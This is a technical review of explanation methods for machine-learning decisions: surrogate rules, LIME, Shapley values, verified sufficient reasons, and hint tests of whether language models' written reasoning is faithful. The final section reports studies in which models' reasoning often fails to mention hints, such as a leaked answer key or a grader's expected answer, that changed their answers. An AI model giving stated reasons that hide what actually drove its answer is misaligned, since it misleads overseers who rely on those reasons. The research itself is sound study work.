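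Many of those rules seem to add little. A selection with a median of 4 rules per dataset, chosen to cover 95% of cases, still had a fidelity of 87.3%. The bank would probably find a list of 4 rules more useful than a list of 176 that agrees with the network slightly more often.

The method fails on California Housing. The output there is a house price, so the study measures agreement by $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for a surrogate that does no better than always predicting the average. Each fuzzy rule gives a fixed value, so the rules together can't follow a price that varies smoothly. A bank would have the same problem if its network set interest rates instead of approving or refusing loans. Tekin recommends trees for such models until someone has tested fuzzy rules whose conclusions are formulas.

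The artificial data exposes a different weakness. A network might approve only people with low debts and a long time in their job, or high debts and a short time in their job. Neither input alone predicts the decision, so step 1 can't find useful limits.

The most prominent result in Tekin's paper is a rise in mean fidelity from 73.6%, with a basic method from 1992, to 89.3%. The result covers only random forests, on five datasets. Much of the rise comes from one breast cancer dataset, where the old method scored 41.5% and the new one 95.8%. The paper reports a gain of 10.4 points without that dataset, but its own averages give 6.0. It also reports a p-value of 0.043 for the remaining four datasets, although an exact Wilcoxon test, the test it names, can't give a p-value below 0.0625 with four pairs. Placing the words where the decisions change adds about 2.5 points over the usual placement.

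In the comparison, Anchors' rules matched the black box on 96.3% of the cases they covered, but they covered only 22.8% of cases, and Anchors produced valid rules on only 7 of the 12 classification datasets. Tekin multiplies the two percentages to get an overall score of 22%. That score would be fair if the bank wanted one list of rules for everybody, but it is of little use for judging a letter to our applicant, because Anchors can search for a new rule for each person.

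Tekin also argues that fuzzy rules are easier to read, but did not test this with readers. Tekin counts a condition such as "age over 42" as two items to remember and "age is high" as one. This accounts for most of the reported advantage, because the rules are about equally long. Tekin also criticises the trees for limits such as −0.16, which mean nothing to a doctor. The limits take this form because the study put every input on a common scale, and software could convert them back to ordinary units before printing them.

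In a fuzzy surrogate, unlike a single tree, rules with opposite conclusions can fire at similar strengths, which suggests that the case is borderline. However, this disagreement scored 0.586 for detecting the black box's mistakes, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. The black box's own probabilities scored 0.766. The bank would do better to use those probabilities as the warning and then look at the conflicting rules to see what the conflict is about.

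Tekin, the study's only author, has published the code, so others can check these results. The evidence is good enough to say that fuzzy surrogates can come close to trees on yes-or-no decisions from tabular data, but it does not show that people understand fuzzy surrogates better.

### Fewer rules, and where they come from

Aghaeipoor, Sabokrou and Fernández (2023), in *Fuzzy Rule-Based Explainer Systems for Deep Neural Networks*, use information from inside the network to shorten the list of rules. They first calculate an attribution score for each input in each case. They then write candidate rules from the one, two or three inputs with the highest scores, remove redundant rules, and keep those that fit the data best. The surrogate decides each new case by the strongest rule alone, so quoting that rule faithfully explains the surrogate's decision.

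The rule lists are short. For a network that predicted a subtype of breast cancer from the activity of 1,000 genes, the surrogate used only about 30 rules with two conditions each. On artificial data where the answer depended on a combination of two inputs out of ten, five rules reached a fidelity of 93%. The attributions helped here because they come from the whole network and can identify inputs that matter only in combination.

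However, the published method takes each rule's conclusion from the correct answer in the data instead of the network's output. The network only helps to choose the inputs. If the network wrongly refuses a group of applicants who went on to repay, these rules would learn to approve them and could not explain the refusals. The fidelity of such a system comes mainly from both models usually being right.

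Aghaeipoor and colleagues distrust one of their better fidelity scores. On a dataset where some classes were much rarer than others, two surrogates scored highest with two or three rules, too few to cover all the classes.

Vilone and Longo compared five methods for extracting rules from neural networks, using 15 datasets and eight measures, including fidelity, number of rules and rule overlap. No method was best overall. C4.5Rule-PANE had the highest fidelity but produced by far the longest rule lists. RxREN and RxNCM produced the shortest lists, but their rules often overlapped because both methods process each input separately and don't capture how inputs work together.

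REFNE limits each rule to three conditions, on the grounds that people can't follow longer ones. Its explanations were still long, because it produced thousands of rules for most datasets. It also left some cases without a rule on most datasets, and it found no acceptable rules at all for a set of chess positions. A bank using such a method would have no explanation to give some applicants.

Vilone and Longo thought TREPAN struck the best balance, with small sets of rules that did not overlap. But its rules covered every possible output on only five of the 15 datasets. The researchers had capped the size of its trees to save computing time, so larger trees might have covered more outputs.

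### If the copy were perfect

Rudin thinks banks and courts should not rely on surrogates. She argues that a completely faithful explanation would make the original model unnecessary, and that any other explanation must be wrong in some cases. An explanation that is right for 90% of cases is wrong for the other 10%, and people who can't tell which cases those are can't trust any of the explanations.

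Lal and Mithal's complete lists test the first half of this argument. The bank could replace the network with the 12,802 rules without changing any decision. But it would gain very little, because nobody could understand the system by reading that many rules.

A complete list of rules is more useful for explaining a single decision. Our applicant needs only the rule that led to her refusal, and with nine inputs that rule can have at most nine conditions. Rudin's argument doesn't apply to short, exact local explanations like this one, although so far they depend on very small networks and inputs sorted into a few ranges.

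The other half of the argument is right about a surrogate as a whole, but the bank can check whether the surrogate is wrong about a particular person. It can check that the tree and the network give the same decision, and it can also test the tree's reasons. If the tree implies that our applicant would get the loan with debts under 40%, the bank can run her application through the network with debts of 39%. If the network still rejects it, the explanation is wrong and the bank should not give it to her. A few checks like this can't prove that the explanation is right, but they take almost no effort and would catch the postcode error.

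Rudin proposes making the decision with a readable model instead. The bank could use its surrogate tree for this, and the tree's rules would then be the actual decision rules rather than an approximation of them. The bank would need to know how many more mistakes the tree would make than the network.

### What a readable model costs in accuracy

Rudin argues that replacing a neural network with a readable model often loses almost no accuracy when the inputs are meaningful and well prepared, as in a table of loan applications. Lal and Mithal report the accuracy of each of their models.

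| Dataset | Tree trained on the data | Tree trained on the network's outputs | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 84.3% | 84.5% | 85.4% |
| Contraception | 61.0% | 65.1% | 64.7% |
| Nursery | 97.5% | 97.5% | 98.8% |
| Cars | 93.4% | 96.0% | 96.2% |

An ordinary decision tree was between 1.1 and 3.7 points less accurate than the network. A tree trained on the network's outputs was never more than 1.3 points less accurate, and on the Contraception dataset it was slightly more accurate. This may be because the network's outputs are more regular than the real data, which makes them easier for a small tree to learn. These networks were tiny, and a larger one might have outperformed the trees by more. Even so, a bank that has a network should try training a tree on its outputs and using the tree to make decisions instead.

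Losing even one percentage point of accuracy means 100 more wrong decisions in 10,000 applications. The bank has to weigh these against the mistakes it would find and correct because its staff and applicants could read the rules, a benefit that accuracy scores don't measure.

*An Empirical Comparison of Interpretable Models to Post-Hoc Explanations* (2023) tests Rudin's proposal more directly. It compares two sets of rules with a random forest. One method, GLocalX, built its rules to imitate the forest, while the other, JRip, learned its rules from the data without using the forest. Across several datasets, including German credit records, JRip was slightly more accurate than GLocalX. On the Adult Income dataset, it also agreed with the forest more often than GLocalX did.

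JRip had an advantage because it learned from 80% of the records and GLocalX from 20%. But the result is still a problem for surrogates, because rules learned without using the forest matched its outputs as well as rules made to explain it. The two methods also produced very different rules for Adult Income, so an applicant could get different reasons for the same decision depending on which method the bank used.

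The results of Aghaeipoor and colleagues suggest the opposite. They also trained fuzzy rules directly on the data, without a network, and these rules did clearly worse than the networks on the gene data and the artificial data. They conclude that the network is necessary. But their direct method was a basic one from the 1990s that put every input into every rule, which is a severe handicap with 1,000 genes. A modern method that selects its inputs might have done much better. The final rules they found with the networks' help were also about as accurate as the networks, according to a statistical test on six datasets, so a hospital could use the network to find the rules and then decide by the rules alone.

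The choice of readable model can matter as much as the choice between a readable model and a network. For example, a few ordinary rules outperformed a fuzzy classifier on the Australian credit data that Fernandez-Peralta and colleagues used. A bank therefore can't conclude that it needs a black box just because one readable model was inaccurate.

### Photographs and text

These comparisons all use tables, where each column already means something. A photograph consists of pixels, and a rule such as "if pixel 4,017 is bright, the animal is a cat" would explain nothing even if it were accurate. Aghaeipoor and colleagues extracted rules for recognising printed letters, but from 16 measurements that others had already calculated from the images. They leave working with the images directly to later work, and Tekin likewise limits claims about the method to tables.

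Before rules can be applied to photographs, another neural network usually has to turn the pixels into named features, such as "has whiskers". The rules then faithfully explain the step from whiskers to "cat", but not why the network detected whiskers. Rudin favours a different design, in which a network compares parts of a new image with parts of training images and shows the matches to the user. She argues that this need not make the network less accurate. The user can see which parts matched, but not always what similarity the match was based on.

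Rules are more readable for text because words have meanings of their own. Vilone and Longo give the phrase "not bad" as an example of an anchor for a positive review. But the same words can appear in "not bad enough to return", and a list of rules covering every such context would be very long. Freedman and colleagues' claim-checking system needs no such list and lost little accuracy, but only its final calculation can be inspected.

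## Scoring the inputs of a neural network, and proving which ones mattered

An attribution method explains one output by giving each input a number instead of stating a rule. The bank might tell the applicant that her debts contributed 0.46 towards the refusal and her income 0.08. Different methods calculate different quantities, and the numbers alone, though they look exact, don't show which quantity they represent.

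The small network from whose weights we derived a table of rules is a useful example because we already know all its decisions. It refuses people whose debts exceed 40% of their income, unless they have been in their job for at least 5 years and earn at least 35 thousand.

### LIME: a formula that holds near one applicant

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who later developed Anchors, published LIME in 2016. It works in four steps.

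1. Make altered copies of the applicant by changing some of her inputs.
2. Run each copy through the network.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the more closely the copy resembles her.
4. Fit a linear formula to the network's outputs, so that errors on heavily weighted copies cost most.

Let $z_i$ be 1 if copy $z$ keeps her value for input $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, let $f(z)$ be 1 if the network refuses the copy, and let $w(z)$ be the copy's weight. LIME chooses the numbers $b_i$ that minimise

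$$\sum_z w(z)\Big(f(z) - b_0 - \sum_i b_i z_i\Big)^2,$$

and these numbers are the scores. With three yes-or-no inputs there are only eight possible copies, so we can use them all. If each changed input halves a copy's weight, her heavy debts score 0.89, and her short time in the job and low income score 0.22 each. If each change cuts the weight to a tenth, the scores are 0.99, 0.08 and 0.08. The network and the applicant are the same in both calculations, and only the meaning of "near" has changed.

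The scores describe the fitted formula, which can differ from the network's output even for cases close to hers. With the first weighting, the formula gives 0.59 for someone with her debts, a long time in the job and a higher income. That is nearer to refusal than to approval, but the network approves such people. A straight-line formula can't show that the longer time in the job and the higher income work only together. *Feature-Function Curvature Analysis* (2025) lists this limitation among LIME's known weaknesses, along with its sensitivity to how the copies are made.

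### Shapley values: an average over every order

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, takes its scores from game theory, where Shapley values divide the winnings of a team among its players. The players here are the inputs. Let $v(S)$ be the network's average output when the inputs in the set $S$ have the applicant's values and the rest vary. If there are $n$ inputs in the set $N$, the score of input $i$ is

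$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big).$$

The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$. So the formula fixes her inputs one at a time, in every order, and averages how much fixing input $i$ changes the output. If all eight kinds of applicant are equally common, the network refuses 37.5% of them, and fixing all three inputs raises this to 100%.

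| Order | Heavy debts | Short time in job | Low income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debts, job, income | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Debts, income, job | 0.375 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Job, debts, income | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Job, income, debts | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Income, debts, job | 0.5 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Income, job, debts | 0.5 | 0 | 0.125 |
| **Average** | **0.458** | **0.083** | **0.083** |

The scores add up to 0.625, the difference between the average applicant's result and hers. They don't measure how the result would change if she changed one of the inputs. Removing her heavy debts, for example, would turn the refusal into an approval, not just lower the result by the debts' score of 0.458.

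SHAP's reputation rests partly on a proof of uniqueness. In *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, a bachelor's thesis, van Batenburg (2025) proves that only Shapley values meet four conditions. The scores must add up as above, missing inputs must score 0, inputs with equal contributions must score equally, and an input whose contributions grow must not get a lower score. Lundberg and Lee had claimed that the equal-contributions condition follows from the last one, but van Batenburg gives a counterexample. The proof applies only once $v$ has been chosen, and each choice of $v$ has its own unique Shapley values.

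*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) compares two common choices. The interventional version varies the free inputs independently of the fixed ones. The observational version varies them only as they vary among people who share the fixed values. Suppose the bank that refuses everyone who earns under 35 thousand is in a region where postcode reveals who does, and half the applicants are low earners. The interventional version gives a low income a score of 0.5 and the postcode 0. The observational version gives them 0.25 each, although the bank never uses the postcode. The interventional version is the faithful one here, but it depends on the network's output for low earners in rich postcodes, who don't exist in this region, and a network's behaviour on such inputs can be arbitrary.

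The number of sets $S$ doubles with every input, so 30 inputs give about a billion sets. Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025) note in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* that exact Shapley values can be computed in manageable time for decision trees, but that computing them for neural networks is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as networks grow. Most software therefore estimates the values. Van Batenburg also proves that Shapley values solve a weighted linear regression, so a program can estimate them by sampling some of the sets and fitting a formula, much as LIME does.

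### Gradient maps: the slope at one point

A gradient gives the rate at which the output changes when one input changes very slightly. Let $D$ and $I$ be 1 for heavy debts and low income, and $J$ be 1 for a long time in the job. The network refuses if this score is above 0:

$$\max(0,\,2D+I-1)\;-\;\max(0,\,2J-D)\;-\;0.5.$$

For our applicant, the slope is 2 for debts, 1 for income and 0 for the job. The job's slope is 0 because the second bracket is well below zero for her. A tiny increase in $J$ keeps it below zero, although a large one would raise it above zero.

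For a photograph, software calculates a slope for every pixel and displays the result as a map of bright and dark spots. Raw maps are noisy. *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes SmoothGrad as a method for sharpening them. Integrated gradients adds up the slopes along a straight line from a baseline to the actual case. If the baseline is an applicant with light debts, a long time in the job and a higher income, our applicant's debts score 2, her short time in the job 1.33 and her low income 0.67.

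### One refusal, five sets of scores

| Method | Output explained | Heavy debts | Short time in job | Low income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Score | 2.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | Score | 2.00 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| Shapley values | Score | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Shapley values | Decision | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| LIME, weight halved per change | Decision | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

All five methods rank her debts first. One ranks her income second, two rank her time in the job second, and two rank those inputs equally, though none of the five contains an arithmetic mistake.

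The same disagreement appears on a larger scale in real networks. In 2022 Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four benchmarks. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that the median rank correlations between methods were below 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports that practitioners in the same study could not reliably resolve the disagreements.

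*Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that most reported disagreement between methods is expected, because they compute different quantities. Its protocol starts by checking that both methods explain the same output, and the two Shapley rows above show why. *GRANITE* (2026) reports two further causes: how a method treats inputs that work in combination, and how it treats correlated inputs. This helps an engineer, who can match the settings, but the applicant gets only one set of numbers, without the settings. A bank that sends her scores should at least name the method, the output and the comparison group.

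Some of the variation is due to chance. LIME and the sampling version of SHAP draw their copies at random, so a second run on the same case gives different scores. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) therefore explains each of 120 cases with several random seeds and measures this noise before attributing any change in the scores to something else. A bank could do the same and avoid ranking two inputs whose scores differ by less than the noise.

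*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) points out that two methods can also agree without either being faithful. In the table, LIME and the Shapley values for the decision both give job and income small, equal scores. Neither shows that, given her debts, her job alone or her income alone was enough for the refusal.

### An input that could not have changed the answer

Joao Marques-Silva and colleagues have argued since 2023 that Shapley values are wrong for explanation even when calculated exactly. A system with two inputs is enough to illustrate their objection. The first input is 1 if the applicant has a guarantor, and the second is 1 if the applicant has heavy debts. The system outputs 0, a refusal, only when the first input is 0 and the second is 1.

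Take an applicant with a guarantor and heavy debts, the case (1, 1). The guarantor alone settles the approval, so the debts belong to no sufficient reason. Marques-Silva and colleagues call such an input irrelevant. If all four combinations are equally likely, the averages are

$$v(\varnothing)=0.75,\quad v(\{1\})=1,\quad v(\{2\})=0.5,\quad v(\{1,2\})=1.$$

The guarantor's score is 0.375, the average of $1-0.75$ and $1-0.5$. The score for debts is −0.125, the average of $0.5-0.75$ and $1-1$. The guarantor settled the result, so debts could not have changed it, but their score is still a third as large as the guarantor's in absolute value.

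*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a stronger counterexample, a model with two yes-or-no inputs whose output is 1 whenever the first is yes. When the first is no, the output is 1.5 if the second is yes and −0.5 otherwise. When both inputs are yes, the first alone determines the output, yet it scores exactly 0, while the second scores 0.25. The first input scores 0 because its two effects on the average output cancel. Fixing it before the second input raises the average from 0.75 to 1, and fixing it after the second lowers the average from 1.25 to 1.

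The problem does not depend on unusual output values. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for any number of inputs, there are yes-or-no functions in which an irrelevant input scores higher than a relevant one. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) presents a decision tree in which an irrelevant input gets the highest score. Létoffé and colleagues construct a model whose output has no jumps and can change only at a limited rate, yet the input that decides the output still scores 0.

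### The case for average effects

A defender of Shapley values can accept all of these calculations, because the values correctly describe average effects in the system. Each value is the average change in the expected output when we learn that input, taken over all the orders in which we could learn the inputs. Learning first that an applicant has heavy debts lowers the expected approval rate from 75% to 50%, a change of −0.25. Learning it second changes nothing, so the average is −0.125.

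Calling the debts "irrelevant" is also a stronger claim than it seems. If the applicant lost the guarantor, the system would refuse the loan, but only because the debts are heavy. The debts therefore affect how secure the approval is, and a statement that only the guarantor mattered leaves this out.

I would put the weight of the objection elsewhere, on what readers take the number to mean.

Létoffé and colleagues call a score misleading if it is zero for a relevant input or nonzero for an irrelevant one. An applicant who reads "your debts: −0.125" will probably take the score to mean that her debts mattered in her own case, but it also depends on other applicants. If 90% of them had guarantors, the same debts in the same system would score −0.025. Such an average can show an engineer which inputs tend to move the output, but an applicant who wants to know what decided her case needs a sufficient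 reason.

The counterexamples don't show how often this matters, because researchers built them to make the point. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* leaves the question of how common such functions are to later research. Létoffé and colleagues conclude that the main findings of the many publications that used SHAP need reassessment, but constructed cases can't support a conclusion that broad.

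### Asking a solver for a proof

The deletion algorithm for decision trees also works for neural networks, as *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) describes. But for a network, checking whether an input can be deleted requires a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no permitted change alters the decision.

The verifier first calculates a lower bound on the score. If our applicant's debts and time in the job stay fixed and her income varies, the first bracket of the loan network stays between 1 and 2 and the second stays at 0, so the score can't fall below 0.5. She is refused whatever her income, and the verifier removes income from the explanation. If her time in the job varies as well, the bound falls to −0.5, so the verifier looks for an actual counterexample. It finds one, a person with a long time in the job and a higher income, and therefore keeps time in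 the job in the explanation. Her debts stay too, which leaves debts and time in the job as a sufficient reason for the refusal. Removing time in the job first would have given the other sufficient reason, debts and income.

In a larger network, the bound is often too loose to prove anything. If the verifier also finds no counterexample, it splits the problem in two, one part where a certain neuron is above 0 and one where it is not, and tries again on each. Each part may need splitting again, so the time can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Finding the reason with the fewest inputs is even harder, according to *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026).

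Until 2023 this approach handled networks with a few tens of neurons. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) raised that to several hundred by weakening the guarantee. A distance-limited reason guarantees the output only when every free input stays within a set distance of its actual value. This gives the verifier a much smaller region to search and lets engineers use existing tools that test whether small changes to the input change a network's output.

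The explanation has to include the distance, which is how far the inputs may vary. Suppose a network refuses everyone with debts over 40% of income and an income under 35 thousand. If each of our applicant's numbers may vary by 5%, her debts stay above 42% and her income below 32 thousand. No change within that range can reverse the refusal, so the reason contains no inputs. If the numbers may vary by 20%, either one could change enough to reverse the refusal, so the reason contains both. Each answer is correct, but she learns almost nothing from it unless the bank also states the distance.

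### How large a network the proofs reach

De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, tested distance-limited reasons on image networks with between 20 and about 230,000 neurons. On the small networks, their algorithm was up to 16 times faster than earlier methods. Results for the largest network, which had 17 million weights, were averaged over only three images per dataset. For handwritten digits, a standard reason took about 4 hours per image and contained 452 of the 784 pixels. The verifier had not found a counterexample for any of those pixels, so each may have been included only because time ran out.

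The proposed remedy is to report three groups instead of two: inputs that provably don't matter, inputs with a counterexample, and inputs the verifier could not decide. The method also keeps varying the undecided inputs in later checks, which makes counterexamples easier to find. On the same images, this took 74 minutes and found counterexamples for 207 pixels, with 249 undecided. In the example shown, the pixels with counterexamples trace a change that would turn one digit into another, which is far easier to read than a blot covering half the picture.

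*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) saves time by using only quick, loose bounds at first and removing many inputs at once. Removing inputs in batches is risky because two inputs can each be unnecessary while the pair is not, like our applicant's income and time in the job. The bound therefore adds up the worst effect the whole batch could have. If the bound is loose, the reason is longer than necessary but still sufficient. For one network that reads traffic signs, the method found reasons of 322 inputs in 7 seconds, while the previous best method took 185 seconds to find reasons of 338. The paper describes its reasons as consistently smaller, but for another traffic-sign network they had 333 inputs, compared with 313 for the older method.

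Proofs are now possible for networks hundreds of times larger than in 2023, as long as the distances are small and the reader accepts explanations containing hundreds of pixels. Large language models, with billions of weights, are still far too large. A loan network with a few dozen inputs is a much better candidate, and its reasons would be short enough to print.

A bank could also choose a network whose explanations are easier to compute. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* finds that the shortest sufficient reasons become practical to compute when only small, mostly separate groups of inputs interact. Marzouk and colleagues show that layer width is the obstacle to computing exact Shapley values in networks whose weights and neurons take only two values, and that fixing the width makes the calculation manageable.

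### Scores that respect the proofs

Létoffé and colleagues keep Shapley's formula but replace $v$, which *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) had identified as the cause of the problem. Their $v(S)$ is 1 if the inputs in $S$ are sufficient for the output and 0 otherwise. In the guarantor example, the guarantor now scores 1 and the debts score 0. In the loan network, the applicant's debts score 0.67, and her time in the job and income score 0.17 each. The debts score higher because they belong to both of her sufficient reasons, while the other two inputs belong to one each.

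For complex models, the tool nuSHAP checks sufficiency only on a sample of cases, so its scores match the logic of the sample but not necessarily that of the network. This can again give credit to an input the network ignores. If the sample contains only real applicants, and postcode reveals income, then postcode is sufficient on the sample and gets half the credit at a bank that never uses it.

Létoffé and colleagues compared the top five inputs under nuSHAP and SHAP on ten tables of data and one set of digit images. They report "essentially no correlation", but their figures are more mixed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap was 0 for the digits and below 0.2 for several tables, but 0.84 for a dataset of iris flowers. The two tools clearly rank inputs differently in many cases. nuSHAP does well on relevance by design, so doing well there doesn't show that its ranking is more useful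 to a reader. *Verified SHAP* (2026) instead keeps the usual definition and puts provable bounds around the exact values for neural networks. This removes the sampling error, but an irrelevant input can still get a nonzero score.

### What one explanation reveals about the rest of the system

Günther and colleagues ask what a reader learns from a local explanation beyond the decision itself. Start with all the functions the system could be, given what the reader already knows. The refusal rules out those that would have approved the applicant, and leaves a set $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$. The explanation rules out those that would have produced a different explanation, and leaves a smaller set $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$. They call the explanation informative if the second set is less complex, measured by how well its members can fit random labels:

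$$R(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}) < R(\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}), \qquad\text{where}\quad R(\mathcal{F}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\sup_{g\in\mathcal{F}}\;\frac{s_1\,g(a_1)+\dots+s_n\,g(a_n)}{n}\right].$$

Here $a_1, \dots, a_n$ are random cases and each $s_i$ is set to +1 or −1 by a coin toss. Any reduction counts, so the requirement is weak.

Gradients aren't informative if the system could be any smooth function. Someone could take any such function that refuses our applicant and change it in a tiny region around her so that it has the reported gradient, without changing how it treats everyone else. Shapley values average over many people, but they depend only on the overall average and on people who share at least one exact value with her, and a deep enough decision tree can put those people in tiny leaves of their own. So for trees of unlimited depth, neither Shapley values nor Anchors'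 rules that allow exceptions are informative.

The same explanations become informative once the reader knows that the system is simple. Shapley values on trees are informative if the reader knows a limit on the tree's depth and has enough random cases. Gradients are informative if the reader knows a limit on how steep and how curved the function can be. A rule without exceptions that covers a non-negligible share of applicants is informative even without the depth limit, which counts in favour of proofs.

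These theorems concern what an explanation lets a reader rule out, so an uninformative explanation may still be true. A trained network is also unlikely to be as erratic as the worst function in the set. But the applicant cannot know that, and Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that local post-hoc explanations in their current form could satisfy the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU's AI Act. They suggest that developers disclose how simple or robust the system is, or state a region around the applicant in which the explanation changes only slowly. They prove that such a statement makes gradient explanations informative, provided the slopes have a known limit. The bank would still have to establish that the statement was true, which for a large network probably means using the verifier again.

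## Checking the reasons a language model gives for its answer

A bank could give our applicant's file to a large language model and ask whether to approve the loan, and why. The model might recommend refusal and give her high debts relative to her income as the reason. It generates both the recommendation and the reason as text, with no fixed calculation connecting them. In the claim-checking system of Freedman and colleagues, by contrast, an ordinary program calculates the answer from the written arguments.

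Some models write their reasons after the answer. Others first write a chain of thought, a series of steps leading to the answer. Developers train reasoning models to write long chains of thought, and many of these models keep this text separate from the answer.

### Planting a cause and looking for it in the reasons

Researchers usually don't know what caused a model's answer. In the hint test, they introduce a cause themselves by adding a hint to the prompt, then check whether the model's stated reasons include the hint.

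1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C.
3. Keep only the questions where the answer switches to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the reasons for each of these answers mention the hint.

Suppose the model switches to the hinted option on 60 of 200 questions, and its reasons mention the hint in 24 of those 60. The score is 24/60, or 40%. The other 140 questions don't count because the hint did not visibly change the answer, so there was no apparent influence to report. A bank could run the same test by adding "the branch manager expects a refusal" to some files and checking whether the model's reasons mention the manager.

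Some switches would have happened anyway, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026), a Llama model first answered some problems wrongly and then appeared to switch its answers. When it generated new answers to these problems under the original conditions, it solved 59% of them.

The control is to repeat the questions without a hint. If 10 of the 200 answers move to the option that the hint would have named, about 10 of the 60 switches were probably chance. If all 24 mentions belong to the other 50 switches, the score rises to 48% (24 of 50). A better control is to ask each question many times with and without the hint and compare how often the model chooses each option. *Thought Branches* (2025) does this from different points in the reasoning to find where the hint takes effect.

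### From 25% to 90%

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added biasing cues to the prompts, for example by attributing an answer to an authority figure, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). The cues changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning did not mention them.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues tested two reasoning models with six types of hint on questions from MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1's did so in 39%. Training the models further to get answers right raised these rates only modestly. The rates may still be higher than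 those of older models, since *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention such hints significantly more often than other models do.

Young ran a similar test on 12 reasoning models with public weights, using 498 questions. Scores ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not reliably score higher. Young ran each question once without a hint, at a setting that minimises randomness. This reduces chance changes in the answer, but any added sentence can change a close decision, so a second control with an irrelevant sentence would have helped.

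The scores also depend heavily on the method used to decide whether the reasoning mentions the hint. Young used two methods. In one, the language model Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other searched for keywords first and passed only the unclear cases to a panel of three models.

| Hint | Switched answers | Mentioned, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Mentioned, according to keywords and panel |
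|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the question contain this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A leaked answer key gives this answer | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| **All five** | **10,276** | **69.7%** | **82.6%** |

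The professor's hint shows why the methods disagree. A chain of thought might mention the professor's view, include a plan to check it, and then give other grounds for the same answer. A keyword search counts this as a mention, but a judge looking for dependence on the hint may not. The choice of method also changes the ranking of the models, since Qwen3.5-27B ranks first under the keyword search and the panel but seventh when Claude Sonnet 4 is the judge.

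Results from different studies are also hard to compare. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice its earlier 39%. Young suggests the score was higher because the new hints were more explicit, the judge used a broader definition, and the model itself may have changed. A single percentage is therefore of little use without a description of the hints and the judging method.

The applicant would normally read only the answer text. In a rougher comparison using only keywords, Young found that about 87.5% of thinking texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of answer texts did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress what they have recognised. A simpler possible explanation is that the instructions asked only for one answer, so the replies named an option without giving reasons. Either way, a bank that wants to check a model's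 reasons should keep the thinking text.

Hint tests also become less useful as models improve. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, note that newer models follow misleading hints less often, which leaves fewer switched answers to examine. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) uses no hints and instead looks for inconsistencies, such as the same answer to two contradictory questions. A bank might ask whether applicant A is a greater risk than applicant B, then whether B is a greater risk than A. If the model answers yes both times and gives a different sensible reason each time, at least one of those reasons did not decide the answer.

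According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests, and Anthropic and OpenAI differ in how they evaluate and report the faithfulness of written reasoning.

### When silence is misleading

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests do not distinguish unfaithful reasons from incomplete ones. An explanation can leave out a cause without stating anything false. A model's computation is spread over many components, so any short account of it must leave out much of it.

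One of their experiments tests whether reasoning that doesn't mention the hint still carries its influence. Let $x$ be the question, $c$ the reasoning the model writes for it, $c_h$ the reasoning it writes when it also sees the hint, and $p_h$ the probability it gives to the hinted answer. They calculate the average of

$$p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c).$$

The question omits the hint in both terms, so only the reasoning differs. If the hinted answer has a probability of 20% after the original reasoning and 50% after the reasoning written under the hint, the change in reasoning has added 30 percentage points. With a professor's hint, the average difference was above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The reasoning was therefore helping to produce the answer, not just justifying one already chosen.

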